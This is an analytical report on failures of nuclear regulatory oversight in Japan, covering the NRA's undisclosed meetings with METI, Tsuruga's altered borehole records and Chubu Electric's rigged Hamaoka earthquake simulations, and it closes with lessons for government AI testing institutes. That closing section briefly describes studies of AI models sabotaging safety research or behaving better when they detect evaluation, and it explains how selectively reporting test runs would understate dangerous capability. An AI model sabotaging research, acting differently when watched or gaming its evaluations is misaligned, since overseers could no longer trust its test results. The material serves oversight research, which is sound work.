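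In public, officials gave the impression that these talks had not yet begun. On 22 September, an energy agency official told METI's advisory panel that the agency ought to communicate with the regulator, although the two sides had already met five times. At the commission's meeting on 5 October, the head of the Secretariat asked an energy agency official to confirm that METI planned to deal with the limit in its own law. He then said that his staff would need to exchange information with the agency as they worked on the rules, but did not mention that they had been doing so since July. CNIC called these open meetings a farce.

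CNIC also says that someone from the Secretariat's planning division telephoned Hajime Matsukubo, CNIC's secretary general, about a request he had made for documents. He says the caller asked him to change the request, saying that no prior discussions had taken place. If he is right, the Secretariat was denying meetings that it would soon have to admit.

### Whether the meetings harmed the NRA's independence

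At a press conference on 28 December 2022, the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he did not think anyone had done anything that could damage the NRA's independence. He said staff had listened to the energy agency's plans and commented where its documents strayed into safety regulation. The commission had decided in 2020 that how long reactors could operate was not its business, so he said it would have done the same thing even if it had known about the meetings.

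Yamanaka also denied that the commissioners had merely approved a plan written by the staff. He said he had thought for years about how to regulate old reactors without a fixed limit, and that requiring a new approval every ten years was common abroad. The NRA would still count the years a reactor stood idle toward its age, because concrete and other materials deteriorate then too. He thought the real failure was a lack of transparency, since staff should have made the meetings public. He also thought it wrong that the diagram had gone to another ministry without a date or the name of the office that made it.

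The 2020 decision is the best argument on his side, because it came two years before the meetings. The commission also rejected repeated requests from the industry group ATENA to leave shutdown time out of the 40 years. His predecessor, Toyoshi Fuketa, cited that refusal in the Diet in April 2022 as evidence that the regulator was not captured by the industry. METI's bill later gave operators extra time for some shutdowns anyway, by another route.

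Other parts of the defence are weaker. Yamanaka said that he trusted his staff, and he judged the meetings from summaries written by those who had attended. He had seen no more than the journalists had. The energy agency's documents came out later. In one, the agency, which wanted reactors to run longer, gave advice on how the public should see the NRA's work, writing that it was also important for safety regulation not to look as if it had loosened.

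CNIC pointed out a further inconsistency. Yamanaka told a Diet committee in April 2023 that the NRA had considered the lifetime question thoroughly over five years. But in an interview published that January, Fuketa had said that there had been almost no internal discussion of revising the 40-year rule, and that the commission had no need or motive to change it. The two statements may refer to different things, since a commission can discuss its role without discussing a change in the law. Either way, the pressure to change the rule came from METI.

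Some of the most persuasive evidence for the critics came from the commissioners. They approved the new system on 13 February 2023 by four votes to one. Tomoyuki Sugiyama, who voted for it, complained that they had rushed to meet a deadline set by others, which he said an independent body should not do. Nobuhiko Ban, who also voted in favour, was uncomfortable that the commission had settled the legal framework but put off deciding what standards a reactor would have to meet after 60 years. The Diet passed METI's bill that May.

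The commission lost control of its own agenda through the meetings. By October the staff had worked for two months within a structure the energy agency had proposed, and the commissioners did not get a serious chance to consider another one, such as keeping the limit in the reactor law until they had written standards for older reactors. But the meetings do not prove that the NRA changed a safety judgement to please METI. Ministries routinely discuss bills that affect each other's laws, and the Secretariat could hardly have prepared new ageing rules without knowing what METI planned.

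### The publication rule that followed

In January 2023 the commissioners responded by extending the NRA's publication rules to cover the bodies that promote nuclear power. When a reporter asked why this had taken ten years, Yamanaka replied that until then staff had relied on their own principles.

The NRA's head of general affairs warned that ministries might delay telling the regulator about their plans if they knew that everything would become public. Such delays would be a real problem, since the regulator needs to know early about laws that affect it, but they are easier to accept than a system in which the regulator's staff learn of plans long before its commissioners do.

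The new rule did not cover telephone calls or meetings with the Environment Ministry. Yamanaka thought it impractical to record calls, although the head of the planning division had said that he often spoke to the energy agency by telephone and kept no records. The leaked diagram had gone to the Environment Ministry, but Yamanaka feared that including every ministry would hamper the NRA's work.

A handover of documents in January 2023 exposed another gap. An official at the Secretariat had written notes on papers the energy agency supplied in 2022. After someone asked for the papers to be disclosed, the official collected a clean set from an energy agency employee at Kasumigaseki underground station and threw the old set away. The Secretariat said the notes were unrelated telephone messages and names, and that it had avoided email because the subject was sensitive. It did not count the handover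 as a meeting, and Yamanaka saw no problem with it. But throwing away papers that people had asked to see was a poor way to restore trust a few weeks after a promise of more transparency.

### What the rule costs

In 2012 the government feared that good officials would not join an agency they couldn't leave, and the NRA's foreign advisers later made a similar criticism. JAIF, the industry association, reported that two of them listed the no-return rule as an obstacle to hiring highly qualified staff. Both were former heads of foreign regulators and had no obvious reason to protect METI. They also emphasised the importance of the NRA's independence, so they were criticising the rule's effect on hiring more than its purpose.

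The no-return rule probably burdens administrators rather than engineers. A pump specialist who joins from a manufacturer would not have worked at the energy agency anyway, and the rule doesn't stop that person from returning to industry. A graduate who wants a career in nuclear safety also gives up little. An ambitious 35-year-old administrator at METI would give up much more, because the move would rule out the ministry's best-known energy posts. In 2015, the Secretariat said it lacked administrators of about that age.

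Staff numbers do not suggest that the end of the exception in 2017 drove people away or put them off joining. The Cabinet Office reports that the NRA had 955 staff in January 2017, with almost 99 per cent of its posts filled. By April 2019 it had 988 staff but had filled only about 94 per cent of its posts, because the government had added nearly 90 in the meantime. These totals do not measure the quality of the applicants, which was the advisers' concern, and there may have been a shortage of administrators offset by a larger number of engineers.

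Easing the rule would be the wrong way to fix that shortage, because METI would once again supply managers who expected to return to the ministry, and the NRA would have little control over when they left. The NRA would do better to offer early promotion to administrators from ministries with no stake in nuclear power if they agree to stay. The lower house's idea of reserving recruits for the Secretariat would also help, but only after ten or fifteen years.

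### What the rule has achieved

The rule ended METI's practice of sending a new group of officials to the regulator every few years and taking the last group back. Someone who moved across in 2012 and wanted a career in nuclear policy had to build it at the regulator. Toshiyuki Koganeya, a capable administrator from METI who stayed, helped rebuild the inspection system, though he may have stayed without the rule. The merger with JNES and the NRA's own hiring also helped reduce METI's share of the staff.

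The rule is probably much stronger than the financial regulator's was. It covers everyone, and it is part of an Act, so a government could not send a senior official back to the energy agency without breaking the law or asking the Diet to change it. It has also now lasted three years longer than the financial regulator's rule had when the 2009 reshuffle broke it. The most likely way around it is through the offices it leaves out.

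The events of 2022 best show the rule's limits. The exception had expired almost five years earlier, so no one from the Secretariat at those seven meetings could legally transfer straight to the energy agency. They still cooperated closely with it and left their own commissioners out. Old ties to METI may explain this, since the planning division's head and his most senior superiors were former METI officials. But Japanese ministries normally settle the details of a bill among officials before any public debate. That would explain it about as well, and a Secretariat run by people from other ministries might have done the same.

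Publication and a more assertive commission would address that problem better than tighter career rules. With little effort, the commissioners could require staff to tell them within days when another ministry proposes changing the laws the commission administers.

When the METI officials who moved to the NRA in 2012 retire, the agency may have to fill some of its top posts with officials on loan, because it has few career administrators of the right age to replace them. Officials from the Environment Ministry or the police could then run the Secretariat for two or three years and go back, which the rule allows because their ministries do not promote nuclear power. They would have little reason to favour the operators, but they would be generalists on short postings, like the managers who ran NISA.

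## Can the NRA check what operators tell it? Tsuruga and Hamaoka

Two restart applications have tested whether the NRA can judge an operator's evidence for itself. At Tsuruga, its reviewers noticed that the operator had altered geological records, and in 2024 the NRA refused to let the reactor restart. At Hamaoka, its reviewers accepted an earthquake calculation that the operator had been rigging for about a decade, and the NRA learned of this only from an informant.

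### The altered borehole records at Tsuruga

Japan Atomic Power applied for a conformity review of Tsuruga's reactor 2 in November 2015. An expert panel, whose draft report Nayuki had leaked to the company in 2013, had concluded that a fault under the reactor could be active. The company argued in its application that the fault was not active.

Under the post-2013 standards, an operator cannot keep important safety equipment above an active fault, because a building designed for strong shaking can still break if the ground under it slips. A fault counts as active unless the operator can rule out movement in roughly the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. The reviewers therefore needed only a good reason to doubt the company's claim that nothing had moved.

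Much of the evidence came from boreholes, where geologists drill out long cores of rock and record what they see. Where a core crosses a fault, soft (unconsolidated) crushed material can mean that the fault moved fairly recently, and hardened (consolidated) material that it has been still for a long time. In February 2020, NRA reviewers noticed that the company's latest documents described some cores differently from its earlier ones, with material in dozens of places changed from unconsolidated to consolidated.

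Japan Atomic Power said it had replaced descriptions made by eye with results from a microscope. The microscope results may well have been more accurate, but the company had overwritten the original observations instead of adding to them, and a change from soft to hard helped its case.

The NRA halted the review in August 2021 and inspected how the company handled its data. It resumed the review in December 2022, found more errors, and in April 2023 told the company to correct and resubmit the disputed part of its application by the end of August.

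The reviewers then concentrated on whether a fault about 300 metres north of the reactor building had moved in the relevant period and whether it continued under the reactor. The company argued that undisturbed sediment above the fault was old enough to show that it had not moved in that period, and that the fault ended before it reached the building. The reviewers concluded in July 2024 that the company had not ruled out either possibility. The commissioners approved a draft rejection in August and formally rejected the application on 13 November 2024, the first rejection under the new standards. The company said it would do more surveys and apply again.

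The Tsuruga case is good evidence that the NRA can read an application critically. The agency's staff understood borehole records well enough to see why one changed word mattered, and the commissioners were willing to refuse a company that could lose its reactor. But the reviewers also had some luck, because the original descriptions were already in the NRA's files and the expert panel had drawn attention to the ground under the plant years earlier. At Hamaoka, the evidence of misconduct was in documents the NRA had not asked for.

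### How engineers calculate the design-basis ground motion

Hamaoka is Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant. It is on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, near the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench where scientists expect a very large earthquake. Chubu closed the plant in May 2011 at the request of Prime Minister Naoto Kan. It applied for a conformity review of reactor 4 in February 2014 and reactor 3 in June 2015.

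Slides that Chubu Electric filed with the NRA describe two ways of estimating the shaking from a possible earthquake. The simpler one uses formulas based on past earthquakes to estimate the shaking from the size and distance of a new one. The other simulates how the fault breaks, and can show the effect of details such as which parts of it release the strongest waves. Chubu rigged its results from the simulations, which work roughly like this:

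1. Engineers choose an earthquake that could affect the plant and build a computer model of the fault, including its position, depth and strongest patches.
2. The program divides the fault into small cells and treats each as the source of a small earthquake. It adds up their waves to get the shaking at the plant.
3. Nobody can know exactly how each cell would break, so the program fills in some details with random numbers. A second run with different random numbers gives somewhat different shaking.
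4. The engineers do 20 runs and work out the average strength of the shaking. They do this separately for slow and fast vibrations, because a tall building and a short pipe respond to different ones.
5. They choose the run closest to the average, which they call the representative wave. They need a real run because they have to feed a second-by-second record of shaking into their models of buildings and equipment, and an average is not such a record.

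The engineers repeat this for many earthquakes and assumptions (225 cases for Chubu). They compare the results with a smooth curve based on the simpler method, and the design-basis ground motion has to cover both.

Chubu's curve for the part of the site with reactors 3 and 4 peaked at 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. If a simulated earthquake had produced shaking well above the curve, the company would have had to assume stronger shaking and possibly strengthen the plant.

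Some critics object to the method even when a company uses it honestly. Chihiro Kamisawa's *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (CNIC, 2026) calls it only a rough assessment of a plant's capacity to withstand earthquakes. About half of the runs will be stronger than the average, so the method relies on engineers making cautious assumptions about the fault itself.

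### What Chubu told the NRA, and what it did

At a review meeting in January 2019, Chubu told the NRA that it made 20 runs for each case and chose the one closest to their average. Chubu's report to METI and the NRA of 31 March 2026 admitted that in many of the 225 cases it had instead used two methods to get the result it wanted.

| | Choosing among sets | Building a set around a chosen run |
|---|---|---|
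| What Chubu did | Made many sets of 20 runs, for example 100, and showed the NRA one | Chose a run it liked from all the sets, then picked 19 others so that it was closest to their average |
| When | From 2012 at the latest to fiscal 2021 | 2018 to about 2019 |
| Cases confirmed by the contractor's reports | At least 105 | At least 3 |
| Cases according to staff | | 80 |

Chubu began using the second method in response to demands from the NRA. In May 2018, NRA reviewers told the company to include A-17, a fault close to the site, even though it had left no trace at the surface. They also told it to assume that earthquakes on nearby faults could start at a shallower depth than the 8 kilometres in its application, and Chubu changed the figure to 5. Both demands made the calculated shaking stronger. When Chubu's engineers could not find a suitable run by choosing among sets, they put all the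 runs, about 2,000 in the example in the company's report, into a spreadsheet and looked for ones that stayed under the design curve.

They later did the same for earthquakes in which the plate boundary and a nearby fault break together, which they expected to give harsher results. For these, they accepted runs up to about 1.1 times the curve and consulted the engineers responsible for buildings and equipment before the final choice.

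The NRA's reviewers had therefore judged the fault well, but Chubu cancelled out some of the effect when it selected the runs. Kamisawa guessed that the company wanted to avoid going far above 1,200 gal, and its description of the steps supports his guess.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that engineers make 100 sets of 20 runs, and that the strength of shaking varies from run to run in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average. The average of a set then has a standard deviation 1/√20 as large, or about 4.5 per cent. The lowest of the 100 set averages will typically be about 2.5 of these smaller standard deviations below the true average. By choosing that set, the company would lower its estimate of the shaking by about 11 per cent without changing anything in its model of the earthquake.

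Engineers have more freedom if they choose a run first and build the set around it. Of 2,000 runs, about 45 would be more than two standard deviations below the average, and the engineers could make any of them the representative wave by choosing the other 19 to match.

How much Chubu lowered its estimate of the shaking is still in dispute. In its March report, the company could not say what an honest calculation would have produced. In November 2026 NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka told a Diet committee about a report that the estimate had been 10 to 20 per cent too low. *Akahata* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of the lower house, replied in December that this figure came from a single case and was not the average, highest or lowest of all the cases. He accused Yamanaka of playing down the fraud.

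### How long it went on, and who objected

Chubu set up a committee of outside lawyers, which delivered its report on 11 September 2026. Chubu published the report three days later. The committee found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived, Xinhua reported in Chinese.

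The committee concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012 at the latest, but it may have started earlier. In August 2009 an earthquake shook reactor 5 at Hamaoka several times harder than the other reactors and partly exceeded its design limits. An unnamed source said that Chubu began selecting favourable data then, to avoid an order to strengthen the plant, and that a new contractor could produce simulated waves faster (Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026)). If the source is right, NISA had already failed to detect the practice when it approved the safety of reactor 5 in late 2010, before the NRA replaced it.

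In August 2018, someone in the company's nuclear civil engineering department, which did the calculations, pointed out that the review documents did not explain how the company chose the representative wave. Others in the company later said repeatedly that the documents should describe what it actually did, but the company did not correct them. Whistleblowers raised concerns about falsification in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed the concerns, as World Nuclear News reported in *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

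Chubu also had an internal check that the NRA had helped bring about. In May 2018 NRA reviewers complained that the company kept leaving necessary evidence out of its documents, and the following month it appointed experienced specialists from outside the earthquake team to check the documents. But for a long time Chubu did not write this check into its rules, and whoever approved a document did not have to find out whether the team had acted on the specialists' comments.

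The committee attributed the fraud partly to pressure from top management, which had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review, according to an Associated Press story in Japan Today, *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*. The committee did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation. It also found that the engineers had their own excuse, which it called a "justification theory," according to the Nagoya broadcaster CBC (2026).

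Hisashi Wakasugi (2026), a software engineer who blogged about the report, described other causes it gave. The work was so specialised that the company's controls did not function, and managers did not understand what the review involved. Chubu's managers therefore had the same difficulty checking their earthquake team that a regulator can have checking an operator. The report also listed rules that made misconduct unlikely to be discovered.

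### From the tip-off to the withdrawal

In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted Chubu's ground motion of 1,200 gal as broadly appropriate. An informant contacted the NRA Secretariat in February 2025. On 15 May the Secretariat asked Chubu to look into how it had set that figure, and Secretariat officials met with the company four times between then and the end of October. After the first meeting, the earthquake team's department told Chubu's president that it could answer the questions on technical grounds.

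At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, officials asked for the contractor's reports and for a chance to inspect the originals. Less than four weeks later, the department told the company's compliance office that the reports showed the many sets of runs and that the department had no reasonable explanation to give the NRA. Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

The Associated Press reported that the review was suspended in December, but according to Mitsuta's slides, the commissioners decided to suspend it at a meeting on 7 January. A week later the NRA ordered the company to report on the facts and causes, and on 26 January it began an inspection.

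The NRA could probably have moved faster. It took three months to contact Chubu and another five and a half to ask for the documents that settled the matter, though it may have needed some of that time to protect the informant. The Secretariat found that Chubu continued the fraud during the investigation (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026)). The company also overwrote data, and Yamanaka told reporters in July that he suspected a cover-up (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026)). Officials who suspected fraud would have done better to secure the records before asking Chubu to explain them.

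On 14 September Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications and that Hayashi and Katsuno would resign at the end of the month. It submitted the withdrawal documents on 25 September. Hayashi said the company would reapply after reforming itself.

In November Chubu sent METI an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)). It asked Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct occurred, to return half of six months' pay, and a former head of the civil engineering department to return half of two years' salary.

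The NRA had not announced a penalty by early December. According to Xinhua, Japanese media cited unnamed sources as saying that the Secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that the authorities expected to punish Chubu by the end of the year. Because Chubu has already given up its applications, the NRA will have a hard time finding a penalty that matters to the company, at least until it applies again.

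### Why the review missed it

Chubu gave the reviewers 20 runs and a representative wave, which it described as the closest to their average. A reviewer who checked that claim against the 20 runs would have found it correct, because Chubu had chosen the runs to make it correct. Even a careful reviewer could not have discovered the other 99 sets from this material. NISA's officials were in a similar position before 2011, when TEPCO withheld its highest tsunami estimate from them for almost three years, but Chubu also gave the regulator a false account of its method.

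Better seismologists at the NRA might have asked how many runs the company had done in total, an obvious question to anyone who has worked with random simulations. The company would then have had to either admit what it had done or lie much more explicitly. But the NRA's training does not require reviewers to repeat an operator's calculation.

The contractor's reports would have been enough to expose most of what Chubu admitted in March. They confirmed at least 105 cases of choosing among sets, but only 3 cases of the other method, although staff remembered about 80. Chubu often gave its contractor instructions at meetings or by email instead of in a written specification, and did not record why it chose a particular wave.

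Chubu's safety programme required a detailed plan for setting the ground motion, and the company had none. An inspector could have found this without knowing any seismology, but neither the inspectors at the plant nor the reviewers in Tokyo looked at how the earthquake team worked.

Mitsuta's slides also list company employees on loan to the NRA, including one from a Chubu subsidiary who worked in the Hamaoka site office. Another, from Japan Atomic Power, worked in the division that reviews earthquake and tsunami safety. There is no evidence that either affected a case. A site office does not review applications, and the NRA turned down the one from Japan Atomic Power. Still, the NRA could more easily defend its handling of both plants if it had not given those posts to people from these companies.

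### What the NRA has changed

The NRA's response has been modest so far. In January it warned the other operators about the case. In November Yamanaka told the Diet committee that the NRA was considering whether to require operators to make important data traceable, so that a reviewer could follow a figure back to the calculation that produced it. That would directly address the problem at Hamaoka if operators also had to keep the runs they did not use.

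He refused to introduce independent calculations. Tatsumi had asked for them, and said the committee's report showed that Chubu had feared such a check by the NRA more than anything else (*Akahata*). According to the report, Tatsumi added, the company would not have attempted some of the fraud if the NRA had done its own calculations. This is an opposition politician's reading in his own party's newspaper, but it makes sense, because engineers have a strong reason not to rig a calculation they expect someone to repeat.

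The refusal is also odd because the NRA absorbed JNES, which used to run such checks for NISA.

The NRA also has not looked systematically for similar fraud at other plants. Mitsuta's slides from May 2026 quote Yamanaka as saying that the NRA would not carry out a general check of them for the time being. The slides also cite a survey by Tatsumi, which found that at least one of the three firms that did Hamaoka's geological surveys had worked at each of 11 other plants, Ikata being the exception. That does not implicate those plants, because geological surveys are different work from earthquake simulations, and Chubu has not named the contractor that did the simulations. A better reason to check other plants is that any operator using the same method could have done what Chubu did, and would have had much the same motive.

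A smaller incident also hurt the NRA's reputation for handling data carefully. In late November Tatsumi asked for documents that the Secretariat had attached to Yamanaka's briefing notes. A staff member used artificial intelligence to sharpen a blurred chart of ground motion, and the Secretariat sent Tatsumi a version with unreadable text and curves of the wrong shape. The replacement was also wrong, showing acceleration on an axis that should have shown velocity. Yamanaka apologised on 3 December and told the Secretariat to check such material thoroughly. The errors look like carelessness rather than deception, but the Secretariat regulates earthquake safety and did not notice them before sending the charts.

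### Whether a regulator can recompute enough

No regulator can recompute everything, which is the usual reply to critics. Chubu's staff went through about 44,000 pages of review documents and 78,000 pages of supporting evidence when they searched for similar fraud in the application for reactor 4 alone. The NRA has about 200 people for all its reviews. Full recalculation could also encourage operators to rely on the regulator to find their mistakes, a habit that the 2020 inspection reform was partly meant to end.

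But the NRA wouldn't need to recompute everything. It could have chosen 10 of the 225 cases at random and asked for every run the company had made. Since at least 208 cases were improper, the sample would almost certainly have included several of them, and the contractor's reports would have exposed at least some. A small sample is less likely to catch rarer fraud. If a tenth of the cases had been improper, a random sample of 10 would have missed them all about one time in three.

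Independent calculations would help where the records are missing. In the same illustration, suppose the NRA made 20 new runs of one case with Chubu's own model of the fault. Two honest averages of 20 runs typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.56 in one case would be weak evidence. Over ten independent cases, the average gap should shrink to about 0.1 if both sides were honest, and an average gap of 0.56 would be very hard to explain as chance. Ten cases would be manageable for an agency that has its own earthquake researchers.

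An even easier safeguard would be for the NRA to choose the random numbers. The operator would run its model with them, and the NRA could repeat any run and expect the same result. The company could still try other numbers in private, but it couldn't submit those results.

None of this would test whether the fault model is reasonable, because recalculating with a bad model repeats its errors. Judging the model still takes reviewers who know the geology, and in 2018 the NRA's reviewers knew enough to insist on the A-17 fault.

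## What the Japanese case implies for government AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Like NISA's officials, their staff have to judge companies that know more about the technology than they do. Any lesson from Japan is an inference from one country's experience with a very different technology, but the case is still useful because investigators and courts documented in unusual detail how a regulator came to defer to the companies it regulated.

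### What the institutes do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department wrote in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

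The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on renegotiated terms. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, which IFP, a Washington think tank, considers too little for its tasks.

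The EU AI Office, which the European Commission created in January 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

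Before those powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI put the number working on enforcement at about 35, in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The NRA has more than ten times as many people for reviews and inspections. A think tank, Pour Demain, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

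| Body | Does its parent body promote the industry? | Can it demand information? | Can it stop a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | No | No |
| CAISI | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | It can order measures against a risk |
| NISA, until 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the minister |
| NRA | No | Yes | Yes |

NISA had powers that AISI and CAISI lack and still deferred to the operators it regulated, so giving the institutes more powers would not be enough to keep them from deferring to AI companies.

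### Who has compared AI with nuclear regulation

Researchers often look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and sorts them into four groups. Only one group covers safety regulation within a country. The others cover the technology's early years, international security, and international institutions.

Critics of the analogy object that AI is used throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. That defence works well for a cautionary case like Japan's, but it gives governments little reason to copy Japan's reforms.

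Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on Fukushima in *Catastrophic Liability*, citing research by Juraku and Sugawara that found Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". They fear that AI companies could likewise overlook such knowledge about models they use internally, which regulators cannot see. They want companies to document how they deal with risks and why they accept some of them. They compare AI with civilian power plants instead of weapons, but acknowledge that the causes and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear.

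Better records would have helped in 2008, when Sakae Muto postponed TEPCO's tsunami countermeasures without NISA knowing. They would have been less useful at Hamaoka, where Chubu Electric clearly described to the NRA a method that the company had not used. Kierans and colleagues also expect legal liability to motivate companies, but TEPCO was already liable for any accident and still delayed its countermeasures. Liability may work better on AI companies, but the Japanese case is a reason not to depend on it.

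Other writers raise similar concerns without using the Japanese case. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper, warned that a regulator with too little expertise is at greater risk of capture, so it urged governments to invest in AI experts of their own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can happen when well-meaning lawmakers, knowing they lack expertise, ask the dominant companies for it.

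*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes making developers responsible for working out adequate safety practices, while regulators learn from them and build up their own expertise. Japan's NSC gave operators this kind of responsibility in 1991, when it left severe accidents to them, but the regulators never caught up in expertise. The approach is more likely to work if the company has to convince someone with the authority to refuse. NRA inspectors now record a finding when an operator can't justify itself, but AISI and CAISI have no comparable way to put the burden of proof on a company.

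### What companies choose to show

AI evaluators can test the product more directly than nuclear reviewers can. The NRA can't subject the Hamaoka plant to an earthquake, but AISI can run a model repeatedly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use because, unlike a reactor, a model might behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

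Such tests cover only the models a company provides. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which models a company is using internally. An AI regulator may therefore not know that a model exists, whereas NISA knew about the plant even though it did not know about TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate. The paper also describes a circular problem in the law. A regulator may need to know how much computing power went into a model to show that a rule applies, but can't demand that information until it has shown that the rule applies.

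METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, recently got much more access to a company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

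METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

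METR's access still made a difference. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for saying so.

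On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supported a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the information. NAIIC could legally demand documents from TEPCO, but only after the meltdowns.

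Anthropic's argument for secrecy is reasonable, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But that argument doesn't apply to letting officials read the evidence in confidence. The strongest case for giving a government institute a legal right to information is that it could see what the public can't. The institute would also need to act on what it learned, since NISA kept the American measures against a loss of electrical power to itself and did nothing with them.

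Anthropic has been far more open with METR than TEPCO and Chubu were with their regulators, and METR has publicly criticised the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions. But after a pilot review in 2025, METR staff acknowledged that their methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them, a weakness that the NRA's review of Hamaoka shared.

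Chubu's trick with its earthquake simulations would also work on AI tests. Suppose a company gives a model 50 dangerous tasks, and the model has a one in five chance of completing each. If the company runs the test 20 times and reports only the lowest score, that score will typically be about 10 per cent, half the true rate, even though every answer is genuine. As with the earthquake simulations, an evaluator can guard against this by asking for the results of every run.

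### Where the staff come from and where they go

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has put technical people in charge, which NISA never did. According to the institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Morimoto and Sawada wanted this kind of expertise among the senior managers of Japan's regulator.

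These managers may see problems the way their former colleagues do. The NRA faces the same risk when it hires from operators, but AI staff may also hold shares in their old employer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes it a condition that evaluators not own equity in the company they assess. Governments should ask at least as much of their recruits, since an engineer's shares could be worth many years of civil-service pay.

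CAISI apparently turned down a chance to hire a director from the AI companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cites a report that Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was due to become director until the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was joining. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall may be a good choice, but the episode suggests that the department controls who runs the institute, as METI controlled who ran NISA.

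Pay is a much bigger obstacle to hiring experts for government AI institutes than it was for Japan's nuclear regulator. The leading AI companies can pay researchers several times a civil servant's salary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that fixed government pay scales and slow hiring keep experts away, and that competing private bodies would regulate AI better than a single government agency. The AI Security Institute is evidence that governments can hire such people, though not that they can keep them. The institute says it built an unusual structure inside government so it could "operate like a startup".

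CAISI's small budget limits how many people it can hire, even before competition from the companies. If it spent its whole $15 million on staff who cost $300,000 each, it could employ 50 people and buy nothing else. METR, by comparison, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

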